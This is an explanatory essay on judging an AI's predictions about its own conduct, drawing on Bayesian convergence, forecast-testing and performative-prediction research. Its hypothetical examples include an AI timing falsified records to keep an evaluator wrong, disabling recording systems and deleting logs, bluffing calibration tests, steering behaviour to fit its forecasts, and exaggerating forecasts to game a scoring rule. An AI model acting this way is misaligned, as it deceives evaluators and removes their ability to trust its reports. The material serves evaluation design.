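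Bayesian theory implies that, with probability one under P, the probability of any claim in the table tends to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false. This includes harder claims such as "from some point on", which no method can decide on every sequence. The two results are compatible only because P gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which the evaluator fails. Nielsen and Stewart (2019) call this the failure set in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*.

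It can contain fairly ordinary sequences. Suppose an evaluator gives equal weight to two accounts of an AI. In the first, the AI falsifies each record with probability 1/2 forever. In the second, it starts the same way, but before each task there is a 10% chance that it stops falsifying records for good. The claim is that the AI will eventually stop.

| Record so far | Probability that false records will eventually stop |
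|---|---|
| task 1 honest | 0.52 |
| task 2 false | 0.45 |
| tasks 3–4 honest | 0.53 |
| task 5 false | 0.37 |
| tasks 6–8 honest | 0.55 |
| task 9 false | 0.28 |
| tasks 10–13 honest | 0.57 |

Suppose the AI always waits until this probability is above one half and then falsifies the next record. The false records come on tasks 2, 5, 9, 14, 20, 27, 35, 44 and so on, with longer and longer runs of honest records between them. The evaluator changes their mind about the claim infinitely often, although they initially gave probability zero to the set of all sequences on which this would happen.

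### Belot's charge of arrogance

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argues that such certainty is a defect in Bayesian theory. Belot considers claims that no finite record can settle, such as "the sequence is periodic". For every such claim the argument covers, every prior has an infinite failure set, and any finite record can be continued into a sequence in that set.

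Belot calls a prior open-minded about a claim if, after any record, further evidence could still raise the claim's probability to at least one half and other evidence could lower it below one half. The prior in the example above is open-minded. For open-minded priors, the failure set is also large in a topological sense.

The meaning of "large" here comes from a game in which two players take turns extending a record, each adding as many entries as they like. A set of sequences is topologically large, or residual, if the second player can always force the resulting infinite sequence into it. With the prior above, the second player can keep the evaluator changing their mind forever, whatever the first player does. On each turn, the second player adds enough honest entries to push the probability above one half, then one false entry to bring it back down.

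Belot objects that Bayesians must be certain they won't fail. He doesn't blame them for the failures themselves, since every method that stays open-minded fails on a large set of these sequences. An evaluator might reasonably think, "This is the best prior I can find, but there is some chance that it will never lead me to the truth." Under Bayesian theory, that combination of beliefs is incoherent.

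Belot argues that a defender can't dismiss the failure set as far-fetched skeptical possibilities, because observation eventually rules out every false sequence in this setting, and skeptical scenarios don't usually work that way. Another defense would forbid open-minded priors. It counts against this defense that someone who observes a possibly chaotic physical system may have good reason to think that no finite record could settle whether its behavior is periodic.

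The objection also has a version that applies to every prior. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of snow each day, and a critic separates the days when that probability was at least one half from the other days. A Bayesian forecaster is certain that, in the long run, the average forecast in each group will match the share of snowy days in that group, but this is false for a topologically large set of sequences of snowy and snowless days.

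### Replies to Belot

The philosopher Simon Huttegger replies that convergence theorems are better read as results about large finite records. On this reading, an evaluator expects to be close to the truth after enough tasks but allows some chance of being wrong at any particular time. For example, the evaluator in the previous section who gave 0.9 to "no change ever" also gave a prior probability of about 0.0001 to a first violation after task 1,000, so they recognized from the start that they might be almost certain of a false claim at that point. This reading makes evaluators much less arrogant about the decisions they actually face, although they still have to be certain about what would happen over an infinite time.

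Jessi Cisewski and co-authors question whether topological size should guide belief. In a topologically typical sequence, the share of violations never settles, because the second player in the game can always add enough clean tasks to bring it close to 0 and then enough violations to bring it close to 1. An evaluator who gave probability one to every topologically large set would therefore be certain that an AI's violation rate will swing between these extremes forever, and such certainty is not modest. Nielsen and Stewart answer that Belot's argument doesn't need this standard, only the claim that rational people are permitted to doubt their eventual success.

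Adam Elga accepts that such doubt is permissible but denies that all Bayesians must rule it out. The convergence theorems assume countable additivity, which some Bayesians don't consider a requirement of rationality. Without it, an evaluator can give probability 0.5 to the AI never violating its claim and spread the other 0.5 evenly over every possible time of a first violation, with probability zero on each. A clean record then rules out only times that already had probability zero. If the AI never violates its claim, the evaluator stays at 0.5 forever, and they knew in advance that there was an even chance of this.

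*Deceptive Credences* (2020) shows that the modest probabilities proposed by Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart can converge to certainty in a false claim. Suppose an evaluator assigns probability 0.5 to the hypothesis that an AI falsifies 1% of its records forever, and 0.5 to the hypothesis that it falsifies half its records until some unknown task and none afterward. As before, the evaluator spreads the time of the change evenly over all task numbers, so after any finite record they are certain that an AI of the second kind would not have changed yet. If the AI is of the second kind and changes on task 500, each later honest record is about twice as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. The evaluator therefore becomes certain that false records will continue forever, although they have already ended.

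Francesca Zaffora Blando examines how far Belot's result extends in *Pride and Probability*. She finds that Bayesian convergence is topologically typical for simpler classes of problem, while failure can be typical for sufficiently complex ones. The self-predictions above fit this pattern. If the prior gives "never" a positive probability, the failure set for that claim is empty, so Belot's objection does not affect it. The objection begins to matter for claims such as "from some point on".

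The important quantity for an evaluator of an AI is the probability that Q gives to the failure set. Neither the set's probability under P nor its topological size determines this. If the AI in the example knew the evaluator's prior, it could follow its schedule of false records with a few lines of arithmetic. If it did, Q would give probability one to a sequence in the failure set. This is more worrying when a system may be responding to the evaluation than when its errors are accidental.

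### Claims that no sequence settles

A complete, infinite record of the AI's behavior would settle each claim discussed so far, even if no finite part of the record would. Some self-predictions concern things that even the complete record would not show.

Some claims are about what an AI would do under conditions that may never arise. An AI might say, "If someone stole my weights, I would refuse to work for them." If nobody ever steals the weights, the AI will behave the same way whether or not the claim is true. Schulte and Juhl describe the same difficulty in experimental science, where some behavior appears only under conditions an experimenter has to create. The experiment may also permanently change the system, so that other facts about it can no longer be learned. With an AI, a developer can largely avoid such a change by testing a copy and discarding it, as long as the results don't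 enter later training.

Even repeated experiments may not reveal everything a random system can do. They would if the situation recurred without end and every behavior possible in it eventually occurred. But an evaluator who stages a theft 50 times has no guarantee of seeing every possible behavior.

**Versions that nobody runs.** Suppose a developer is choosing between two ways of retraining a model, and the model predicts that it would stay honest after either one. The developer uses the first method and never tries the second. The retrained model's behavior can confirm or disprove only the prediction about the first method. Testing the other prediction would require a second round of training. A model might also make predictions about thousands of possible versions, and no developer could build them all.

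**Motives that make no difference to conduct.** An AI might keep honest records because it values honesty or because it expects someone to check. If it would behave the same way under either motive in every situation that ever arises, no record of its behavior would be evidence for one motive over the other. In Belot's example, someone who learns only the results of a series of coin tosses can find out whether the coin is biased toward heads, but not whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter.

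The same problem arises in the study of human minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clark Glymour argued that no amount of evidence about stimuli and responses can distinguish between some possible mental architectures. Jeffrey Bub then showed that complete behavioral evidence could distinguish them under certain restrictive assumptions about how the parts of the mind connect. To learn about an AI's motives, an evaluator would need either a comparable assumption linking motives to behavior or evidence from inside the system. A motive that would affect behavior in some possible situation is easier to investigate, because the evaluator can try to create that situation.

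**Failures that would end the evaluation.** The claim "I will never disable the system that records my conduct" can be refuted only if evidence of a failure survives. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same AI, and whenever it disables a company's recording system, it deletes the old records too. A researcher who later collects all the surviving records will find no violation in them, whether the AI did this at one company or at 900. A copy of the records kept beyond the AI's reach would reveal the failures, as would even a list of the companies, since it would show whose records were missing.

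An outside record is no help if the failure leaves nobody able to read it. A less severe failure may be visible but still irreversible. Leike describes this problem for agents that learn by trial and error, which can fall into traps they cannot escape while exploring an unknown environment. Leike's guarantee that such an agent's average loss from its mistakes will shrink to zero therefore assumes an environment in which the agent can recover from them. An evaluator who plans to trust an AI until its first violation needs a similar assumption, because the policy is useful only if correction is still possible after that violation.

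## Testing a forecaster who may be bluffing

Besides checking an AI's conduct, an evaluator can check its forecasts by comparing each stated probability with what happened. But a forecaster who knows nothing may be able to choose forecasts that pass the test. An AI could learn to do this without anyone intending it if its training rewarded good scores on such tests.

Suppose a test rejects a forecaster whenever an event occurs that the forecaster gave less than a 10% chance. A forecaster who knows nothing can always pass by announcing 50% every time. But an AI that correctly announces, before each task, a 1% chance that it will falsify its record of the task fails the first time it does so, and the chance of that happening within 100 tasks is 63%.

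A better test would nearly always pass an informed forecaster, one who announces Q's probabilities, and could fail an ignorant one. If an ignorant forecaster can probably pass no matter what happens, the test is manipulable, and passing it is almost no evidence of knowledge.

### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can manipulate a calibration test. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes forecasting as a game against Nature, an imaginary opponent that picks the outcomes. If the forecaster cannot randomize, Nature can make every forecast badly wrong by producing a clean record whenever the forecast probability of one is below 50%, and a false record otherwise. But a forecaster who can randomize can bring the announced probabilities as close as desired to the actual frequencies on every sequence, without knowing anything about the process.

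*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a simple method. The forecaster divides the probabilities into ranges, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and announces only their midpoints. The forecaster also tracks how often the record was clean after forecasts in each range. If some range has never been used, or its share of clean records lies inside it, the forecaster announces its midpoint. Otherwise, there must be two neighboring ranges where clean records have been too common for the lower range and too rare for the upper one, because the share can't be too low for the bottom range or too high for the top one. The forecaster picks one of those two midpoints at random.

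For example, suppose there have been 6 more clean records after forecasts of 45% than the top of that forecast's range (50%) allows, and 3 fewer after forecasts of 55% than the bottom of that forecast's range (also 50%) requires. Under Foster's method, the forecaster announces 45% with probability 1/3 and 55% with probability 2/3. If the next record is clean, either the excess of 6 grows to 6.5, with probability 1/3, or the shortfall of 3 shrinks to 2.5, with probability 2/3. The sum of the two squared errors is 45 now and will be 45.25 on average after the next record, whether that record is clean or false.

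Nature therefore can't make the errors grow quickly. The sum of squares over all ranges rises by at most 1 per task on average, so after 10,000 tasks the expected error in any range is at most 100 records, or 1% of the total. As Foster points out, the randomization hides only the last digit of the forecast. Nature may know the method and every earlier forecast, as long as it doesn't know which of the two neighboring numbers comes next.

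An AI using this method would have a calibrated history of forecasts about its own honesty without knowing what makes it falsify a record. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of this research, contrasts calibration, which guarantees that forecasts will eventually fit the outcomes already seen, with merging, which guarantees a fit to future outcomes. By Lehrer's result, adding any countable list of checks to calibration still does not guarantee merging.

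### Why a deadline makes every test manipulable

A cleverer test might be to pass forecasters who beat a benchmark, such as a fair coin. In an example from *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021), the forecaster announces a probability for every possible record of n tasks, and passes if the forecast gave the actual record a higher probability than the benchmark did.

A forecaster can bluff by picking one possible record at random, declaring it impossible, and raising the benchmark's probabilities for all the others in proportion. This forecast beats the benchmark on every record except the one it ruled out. Ten tasks have 1,024 possible records, so whichever one occurs, the bluff has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing.

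Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that every test of this general kind has the same weakness. Suppose a test gives its verdict by a fixed task n and passes an informed forecaster with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever Q is. Then some random forecasting method passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence, without any knowledge of Q.

Suppose there is a single task, ε is 0.05, and a forecaster announces a 50% chance of a clean record. If 50% is the true probability, a test that fails this forecast after one of the two outcomes will fail an informed forecaster half the time, far more than the 5% that ε allows. So the test has to pass a forecast of 50% whatever happens, and an ignorant forecaster can pass by saying "50%".

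For longer records, the proof again uses a game between the forecaster and Nature. Nature chooses a sequence of n outcomes, and the forecaster chooses a forecasting method. Both may choose at random, and the forecaster wins by passing the test.

Suppose Nature has to reveal the process Q, which gives the odds with which it will choose each sequence. The forecaster can then calculate and announce Q's probability for each next outcome. Since the test passes informed forecasters, this forecaster will pass with probability at least 1 − ε.

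Now suppose the forecaster has to commit to a method before Nature chooses. By the minimax theorem, a player in a game of this kind does no worse by committing first, as long as the player can commit to a random choice. So there is a random method that wins with probability at least 1 − ε against anything Nature does. Since Nature can choose any particular sequence with certainty, the method must pass with at least that probability on every sequence.

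Foster and Vohra's survey suggests that the underlying reason is that Nature gains nothing from randomizing. A lottery over processes is itself a process, and the forecaster could announce that one. For a similar reason, keeping the test secret does not help, because a random choice among tests that pass informed forecasters is itself such a test. Scoring the forecasts does not solve the problem either. A score can rank two forecasters, but to judge one alone, the evaluator must know what score an informed forecaster would get, which depends on how unpredictable Q is.

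### Two theorems on admissible opinions

Pomatto and colleagues drop the common deadline and ask which forecasts a forecaster should be allowed to announce. Before the first task, the forecaster announces an opinion R, which assigns a probability to every event about the infinite sequence. R must be finitely additive, meaning that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. It need not be countably additive.

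R must also allow any event to be split so that one part has any chosen fraction of the event's probability, so no single infinite sequence can have a positive probability. This rules out an AI that gives a positive probability to "I will never falsify a record", unless the record also includes something random, such as a coin toss after each task.

Their definitions are as follows.

- A test assigns to each opinion R a set T(R) of sequences on which the forecaster fails. The evaluator announces the test before hearing R, and every failure must follow from some finite record.
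- A type I error is the rejection of an honest expert. A test limits this error to ε if R(T(R)) ≤ ε for every admissible R, so that an expert who honestly reports R expects to pass with probability at least 1 − ε.
- A strategy is a random choice among finitely many opinions. A test is manipulable with probability q if, for some strategy, the chance of picking an opinion that passes is at least q on every sequence.
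- A test is non-manipulable if, for every strategy, there is a finite record on which every opinion the strategy might pick fails.

An opinion has the merging property if it merges with every Q that is absolutely continuous with respect to it. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, all countably additive opinions have this property, and Pomatto and colleagues show that some others do too. They prove two results:

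1. If the forecaster may announce any opinion, every test that limits type I error to ε is manipulable with probability 1 − ε − δ, for every δ above 0 and up to 1 − ε.
2. If opinions must have the merging property, then for every ε above 0 there is a non-manipulable test that limits type I error to ε.

This connection between merging and testing depends on bluffing. If forecasters always reported honestly, an evaluator could test any opinion by finding an event the forecaster considers improbable and rejecting the opinion if that event occurred.

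### How the non-manipulable test works

The evaluator fixes one infinite sequence in advance. For each opinion R, let t_R be the first task for which the probability under R that the record matches the sequence through that task is at most ε. A forecaster who states R fails if the actual record matches the sequence through task t_R, and passes otherwise.

Suppose the fixed sequence is all clean records, ε is 0.05, and the AI announces a constant violation rate with independent tasks.

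| Announced violation rate | Clean tasks in a row that lead to rejection |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

An honest expert fails with a probability of at most 5%, by the definition of t_R. A bluffer who picks at random among these five rates might pass for a while, but 29,956 clean tasks would discredit all five. The same argument works for any strategy, because a strategy includes only finitely many opinions, so one of them has the latest t_R.

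No single deadline works for all forecasters, because a forecaster can always announce a rate low enough to postpone the verdict. If the evaluator insisted on deciding by task 1,000, a bluffer could announce 0.01%. At that rate, 1,000 clean tasks have a probability of 0.90, so the test could not reject the bluffer for a clean record without also rejecting honest experts, and the bluffer would pass on every sequence.

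The merging property matters because it guarantees that t_R exists. Consider a forecaster who is certain that the AI will eventually falsify a record but, as in Elga's example, considers every task number equally likely for the first false one. This forecaster assigns probability 1 to the first n tasks all being clean, for any finite n. The probability they assign to following the fixed sequence therefore never falls to 0.05, so the test can never reject their opinion.

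Someone who holds such an opinion also fails to learn. Pomatto and colleagues show that an opinion lacks the merging property exactly when it is an average of two different opinions that agree on every finite record. In a version of their example adapted to AI, one opinion is that an AI falsifies half its records forever, and the other is that it stops at an unknown time, with probability again spread evenly over the possible times. Someone who starts at 50-50 between the two stays there, like Elga's evaluator.

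They prove that tests can be manipulated when such opinions are admissible, using the same game as Sandroni's theorem. Without a deadline, the minimax theorem requires Nature's options to include certain limits, which finitely additive probabilities supply. Whatever probability Nature chooses, the forecaster can reply with an admissible opinion that gives at least as much probability to every event that a finite record could establish. Rejection is such an event, and its probability is at most ε under the forecaster's opinion, so it is also at most ε under Nature's choice.

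However, a non-manipulable test can still be poor at detecting bad forecasts. If an AI announces a violation rate of 0.01% and then falsifies its third record, the outcomes no longer match the fixed sequence and the AI passes for good, even though the violation is strong evidence against its forecast. An evaluator can repair this fault by adding other tests. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) note in *A Nonmanipulable Test* that their test stays non-manipulable when combined with others.

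Their test is also stronger. It passes any countably additive process with probability one, and every bluffing strategy fails on all but a topologically small set of sequences. Pomatto and colleagues show that no test can achieve this for all opinions with the merging property. Even so, Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that their test is likely to reject an ignorant forecaster. For any finite list of processes, a bluffer can find forecasts that will probably pass if the true process is on the list. With two processes, announcing their average nearly suffices. If the probability that these forecasts fail is at most 5% under the average, it is at most 10% under either process. An AI that merely repeated the forecasts of an evaluator with two hypotheses would probably pass if either hypothesis were true.

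### What the evaluator has to demand

The AI has to commit to a complete forecast in advance. If it announced one probability at a time, it could give the next record a 1/4 chance of being false, then 1/9, then 1/16, and so on. Its total probability for an unbroken clean record would fall toward 1/2 but never reach 0.05. Taken together, these forecasts would give a single infinite sequence a probability of 1/2, which the rules forbid, but nobody could detect the violation from the forecasts made so far.

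Foster and Vohra's survey reports a general result by Olszewski, Sandroni and Eran Shmaya. When the data could come from any process, a test that passes informed forecasters and uses only the forecasts made along the actual record is manipulable, even without a deadline. To avoid this, the test must also use what the forecaster would have said after other records. With a language model, an evaluator could keep a copy with fixed settings and ask it for forecasts after invented records, as long as the copy answers as it would have if those records were real.

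An evaluator can avoid some of these demands by limiting which forecasts the AI may make and assuming that one of them is correct. Suppose the AI may announce only a constant violation rate, with tasks independent of one another. The evaluator compares its forecast with a benchmark that treats every rate as equally likely, so that each possible number of violations in 1,000 tasks, from 0 to 1,000, has a probability of 1/1,001. The AI passes if the number that occurred had a higher probability than that under its announced rate. After 10 violations, any announced rate between about 0.3% and 2.3% passes.

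An informed forecaster passes this test at least about 99% of the time. If the true rate is drawn at random from the benchmark, no announced rate passes more than about 8% of the time, so for every bluffing strategy there is some true rate at which it passes at most about 8% of the time. The test achieves this within 1,000 tasks. This result is compatible with Sandroni's theorem because the theorem applies only to tests that must pass informed forecasters whatever Q is.

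Pomatto (2021) shows that testing in general depends on such benchmarks. A set of admissible processes is testable if and only if averaging over some prior on the set (or on limits of its members) can produce a forecast whose total variation distance from every process in the set is as close to 1 as desired. This condition holds for the set of processes in which each outcome depends only on the one before. It fails for the set of all processes within a given relative entropy of a first guess, so assuming that the AI behaves roughly like our model of it is not enough to make testing possible. If the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability, an evaluator can use forecasts made one at a time instead of a complete forecast in advance. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) construct a non-manipulable test of this kind in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*.

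The restrictions have drawbacks, though. In the constant-rate example, an AI that honestly doesn't know whether its violation rate is 1% or 3% isn't allowed to say so, because an average of two constant-rate forecasts is inadmissible. The example also assumes that every late-change hypothesis is false. An evaluator worried about such changes would have to admit forecasts that include them, then check that the larger set is still testable.

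Finally, the evaluator needs patience, because the date of the verdict can depend on the forecast. In a test by Al-Najjar, Sandroni and co-authors, described in Foster and Vohra's survey, the forecaster names a date by which it will have learned enough to predict long-run frequencies sharply. An evaluator could refuse dates that are too far off, but this would be another restriction on the forecasts.

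Olszewski and Sandroni suggest using a test to discourage bluffers from taking part. Suppose a forecaster gains 1 unit for taking part and loses 10 if the test rejects it. If the test rejects an informed forecaster with probability at most ε = 0.05, that forecaster expects to gain at least 0.5. An ignorant forecaster can guarantee almost as much if the test is manipulable. If it isn't, the ignorant forecaster's worst case is a net loss of up to 9. This deters forecasters who judge by the worst case, but a more optimistic bluffer may still take part. It is also unclear what would count as a gain or loss for an AI.

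### Comparing several forecasters

Testing becomes much easier if an evaluator has two forecasters and knows that one of them is informed. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test for this case resembles a contest for reputation and can be read as a likelihood-ratio test. The evaluator compares the probabilities that the two forecasters assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

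Suppose each record has a 99% chance of being clean, and the informed forecaster announces 99% while the ignorant one announces 90%. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows by an average of 0.071 per task in the informed forecaster's favor, so it takes about 42 tasks to build a lead of 20 to 1. The chance that the ignorant forecaster ever leads by 20 to 1 is at most 5%, because the ratio in its favor is a martingale that starts at 1. The test gives a result by a fixed date and needs no forecasts about records that didn't occur. If the two forecasts are nearly the same, the ratio may not separate the forecasters, but picking the wrong one then does little harm.

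Feinberg and Stewart instead check whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others announced. On tasks where one forecaster says 90% and the other says 60%, the share of clean records can't be close to both numbers, so if this combination keeps recurring, at least one forecaster fails. An ignorant forecaster who doesn't know what the other will say cannot guarantee a pass.

The comparison works only if a bluffer doesn't know the rival's method. A bluffer who knows both that method and the rule for comparing forecasters is facing a known test, so the impossibility results apply again. Two copies of one model would be unusually able to predict each other's methods. The evaluator also needs some reason to think that at least one forecaster is informed. According to the survey, Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if no forecaster is informed, all of them can independently produce false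 forecasts and still pass a test meant to identify an informed one.

### Limiting the forecaster's computing power

Sandroni's theorem shows that a successful bluff exists but not that anyone could calculate it. The calibration method needs very little computation, but beating other tests can take much more. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes a test in which the outcomes encode a number followed by a possible list of its prime factors, such as 91, 7, 13. A forecaster fails only if the list is correct and the forecaster gave it a probability below ε after seeing the number.

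An informed forecaster rarely fails, because a list with a probability below ε turns up less than ε of the time. But a bluffer who can pass on every sequence must give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then factor a number by drawing about 1/ε lists from the bluffer's forecasts. So if factoring large numbers is hard, which nobody has proved, bluffing on this test is hard too.

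Fortnow and Vohra also show that an evaluator with more computing power than the forecaster can always design a test that the forecaster will fail. If the forecaster doesn't randomize, the evaluator runs the forecasting program and, at each step, picks an outcome to which the program gives a probability of at most 1/2. After five steps, the program has given the resulting sequence a probability of at most 1/32, or about 3%. If that sequence occurs, the test fails any forecaster that gave it a probability below 5%. To use this method on a large AI, the evaluator would need more computing power than the AI uses for its forecasts.

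*Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) constructs a test that a computer can carry out, that uses only the forecasts along the actual record, and that no strategy a computer can carry out will manipulate. The result applies to every AI, since every AI runs on a computer. But it guarantees only that for each strategy there is some process on which it will probably fail, and that process may be nothing like an AI's conduct.

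*Can theories be tested?* (Chung, Lui and Pass, 2013) gives a less encouraging result. It concerns computations that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. If Nature itself is such a computation, then under the paper's basic definitions, an ignorant forecaster that runs in polynomial time can pass, with high probability, every polynomial-time test that informed forecasters pass. This case may be more relevant to self-prediction, because an AI's behavior comes from a program with limited running time.

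### Forecasts that leave the outcomes alone

All of these results assume that the forecaster cannot choose the outcomes, although the outcomes may depend on the forecaster's method and, in the calibration results, on earlier forecasts. Pomatto's definition of a non-manipulable test assumes that the outcomes are independent of the forecaster's random choice of forecast. An AI that predicts its own conduct can break this assumption. It could announce a violation rate of 1%, falsify one record in every hundred, and pass a calibration test by making its forecast come true.

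## When the forecaster also decides what happens

An AI usually has some control over whether its statements about its own future behavior come true. "I will not falsify any records this week" can therefore be a prediction, an intention or a promise, and each calls for different evidence. This control also weakens calibration tests and scoring rules, because both work best when the forecaster cannot affect the outcome.

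### Predictions, intentions and promises

In the 1957 book *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished intention from prediction with the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down everything he buys. The detective should correct his list if it doesn't match what is in the cart, but if the man's own list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought.

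Suppose an AI says it will not falsify any records this week and then falsifies one. If the statement was a prediction, it was inaccurate. If it expressed an intention, the AI failed to carry it out. If it was a promise, the AI also let down anyone who relied on it.

The best evidence for a prediction is the accuracy of similar past predictions. An evaluator judging an intention also needs to know whether the AI will still have it when the time comes, since a language model that decides something in one conversation may have no access to that decision in the next. An evaluator judging a promise also needs to know what the AI would lose by breaking it.

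People often promise things they have reason to think they won't do. In *Evidence and Agency*, Marušić considers someone who promises lifelong fidelity or resolves to quit smoking, knowing how difficult this is. They seem irrational if they believe they will succeed, because the evidence is against it, and insincere if they believe they may well fail. *Promising to Try* (2015) examines Marušić's argument that promising only to try doesn't help, because if trying requires resisting temptation, the evidence counts against this promise too, and if it doesn't, the commitment is inadequate.

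Marušić concludes that we should sometimes believe something even though our evidence is against it. Part of the reasoning, given in the 3:16am interview *evidence agency and bad faith*, is that something difficult may still be entirely up to us, and that a person who gives in to temptation does so freely.

Even if this is right about the person who promises, it doesn't apply to an evaluator, who doesn't decide what the AI does. If 30% of comparable models broke the same promise, the evaluator should start from that figure, however sincere the AI is. An evaluator can also ask for the intention and the forecast separately. An AI might answer that it intends to keep every record honest and puts its chance of success at 97%. Training it to sound fully committed would remove the forecast, which is the more informative part of that answer.

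### Forecasting a choice while making it

Some philosophers deny that an agent can sensibly give probabilities to the options it is choosing between. On this view, an AI deciding whether to report a mistake or hide it cannot sensibly say how likely it is to do either. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) uses bets to argue for this view.

1. The AI can do either, and it prefers to report.
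2. Assume that it has a probability for reporting, equal to the highest price it would pay for a bet that returns 1 unit if it reports.
3. The AI controls whether the bet pays. At any price below 1, buying the bet and reporting is better than reporting without the bet, so the highest price is 1.
4. The AI's probability for reporting is therefore 1, and it is certain that it will report.
5. An agent can deliberate only about options that it considers seriously possible. Hiding the mistake is therefore not an option.
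6. The only options left are ones that a rational agent might choose, so principles of rational choice never rule anything out.

Levi finds this conclusion unacceptable, so he rejects the assumption in step 2. He objects that the probabilities would be "a useless epiphenomenon", because the agent could not use them to weigh its options. He doesn't say that an agent who has them contradicts itself. Wolfgang Spohn had earlier argued that such probabilities play no useful part in deliberation.

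In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz criticizes both philosophers and objects to step 3. An AI might be willing to buy the bet and report, but unwilling to just buy the bet, because it doubts that it will report. Levi replies that such an AI doesn't regard reporting as fully under its control, so it is predicting its conduct and no longer deliberating about it.

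Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, entirely rejects the thesis that people can't assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating. Someone who is deliberating is uncertain what they will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. The thesis also requires probabilities to vanish when deliberation starts and return when it ends, although Bayes' rule allows changes only in response to evidence. It would also prevent an AI that believes a copy of itself will make the same choice from assigning a probability to the copy's choice. Hájek also gives the example of someone choosing between two job offers when one university adds $10,000 to the salary. It seems natural for that person to think they are now more likely to accept that offer, even before they have decided.

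Hájek's cases make it hard to accept a ban on agents assigning probabilities to their own choices. But Levi's argument does show that bets are a poor way to measure those probabilities, because the agent can decide which bets pay.

The dispute matters less for evaluators than it may seem, because Levi allows other people to forecast the choice, and allows the agent to forecast it when not deliberating. On either view, a model asked on Monday what it will do in a separate session on Friday can give a probability. But if it answers by working out what would be best, it may be reporting a decision that is never passed on to the Friday session.

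Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a different limit, that it may sometimes be impossible to predict a free agent's action even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent doesn't choose at random. One possible case is an AI that reads each forecast of its behavior and does the opposite. No definite forecast can be right, but a forecast of 50% would be right if the AI responded to it by tossing a coin.

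### Calibration by steering

An AI that makes its own forecasts come true can be perfectly calibrated without any insight into itself. Suppose that before every task it announces a 90% chance that its record will be honest. It can match that rate by counting tasks and falsifying every tenth record, though it may have no idea what would lead it to falsify records if it weren't counting. It could also pass a finer test by announcing 99% for ordinary tasks and 60% for tasks with a deadline, then keeping to both rates.

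An AI's forecasts of its own behavior are still useful as long as it adjusts its behavior to match them. If it forecasts 90%, an evaluator will be right to believe it. The forecasts become unreliable when the AI can no longer make this adjustment, for example because the session doing the work doesn't know what another session forecast.

To test whether a model is steering its behavior to match its forecasts, the evaluator can ask one copy for forecasts and give the tasks to another copy that never sees those forecasts. If the forecasts are accurate only when the working copy can see them, steering probably explains the accuracy. The evaluator can also tell the working copy that it forecast 70% honest records when it really forecast 90%. If the share of honest records then falls toward 70%, the forecast is influencing the behavior.

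The evaluator's own forecast can have the same effect. A forum post, *foreacting agents*, imagines an agent that is extremely good at predicting what someone will guess about it and wants the guess to be right. An evaluator who guesses that the agent will comply 90% of the time would find that it does, and one who guesses 20% would also be right. Each would have a long record supporting their forecast, but neither record would show what the agent would do if nobody were guessing.

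### Self-fulfilling forecasts as fixed points

When a forecast influences the outcome, let f(p) be the true probability of the event after the forecaster announces p. The forecast is accurate if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast, and

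f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, so the newspaper could announce any of these and be right. If it announced 50%, the true probability would be 47.6%. If it then kept replacing its forecast with the latest true probability, the forecast would fall to 10%, while a forecast that started at 70% would rise to 90%. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine what the AI should say, and its choice of forecast could determine whether the bank survives.

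Evaluators often reward forecasters with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects the best score by announcing its true probability. That guarantee assumes that the announcement doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose the penalty for announcing p is (1 − p)² if the next record is honest and p² if it is false. Suppose also that the AI tends to act in line with what it has said, so that

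f(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p.

Each extra 10 points in the announcement adds 2 points to the true probability. The only fixed point is 0.8.

| Announced probability of an honest record | True probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.178 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.154 |
| 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.160 |

The AI gets the lowest penalty by announcing 0.90, which is 8 points too high. Close to the accurate forecast, a small exaggeration barely reduces accuracy. It also pushes the true probability further from one half, which makes the outcome easier to predict and lowers the penalty by more than the lost accuracy raises it.

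Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is typical. Under mild assumptions about how forecasts influence outcomes, the best-scoring announcement has zero probability of being a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. They also give an upper bound on the error. With the penalty above, this bound is the strength of the influence times the announcement's distance from one half, which here is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the announced and true probabilities was 0.10 on average.

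If there are only two outcomes and the evaluator knows a limit on how strongly the forecast can influence them, a better scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. But that rule must reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. For example, it might have to pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every influence of a given strength.

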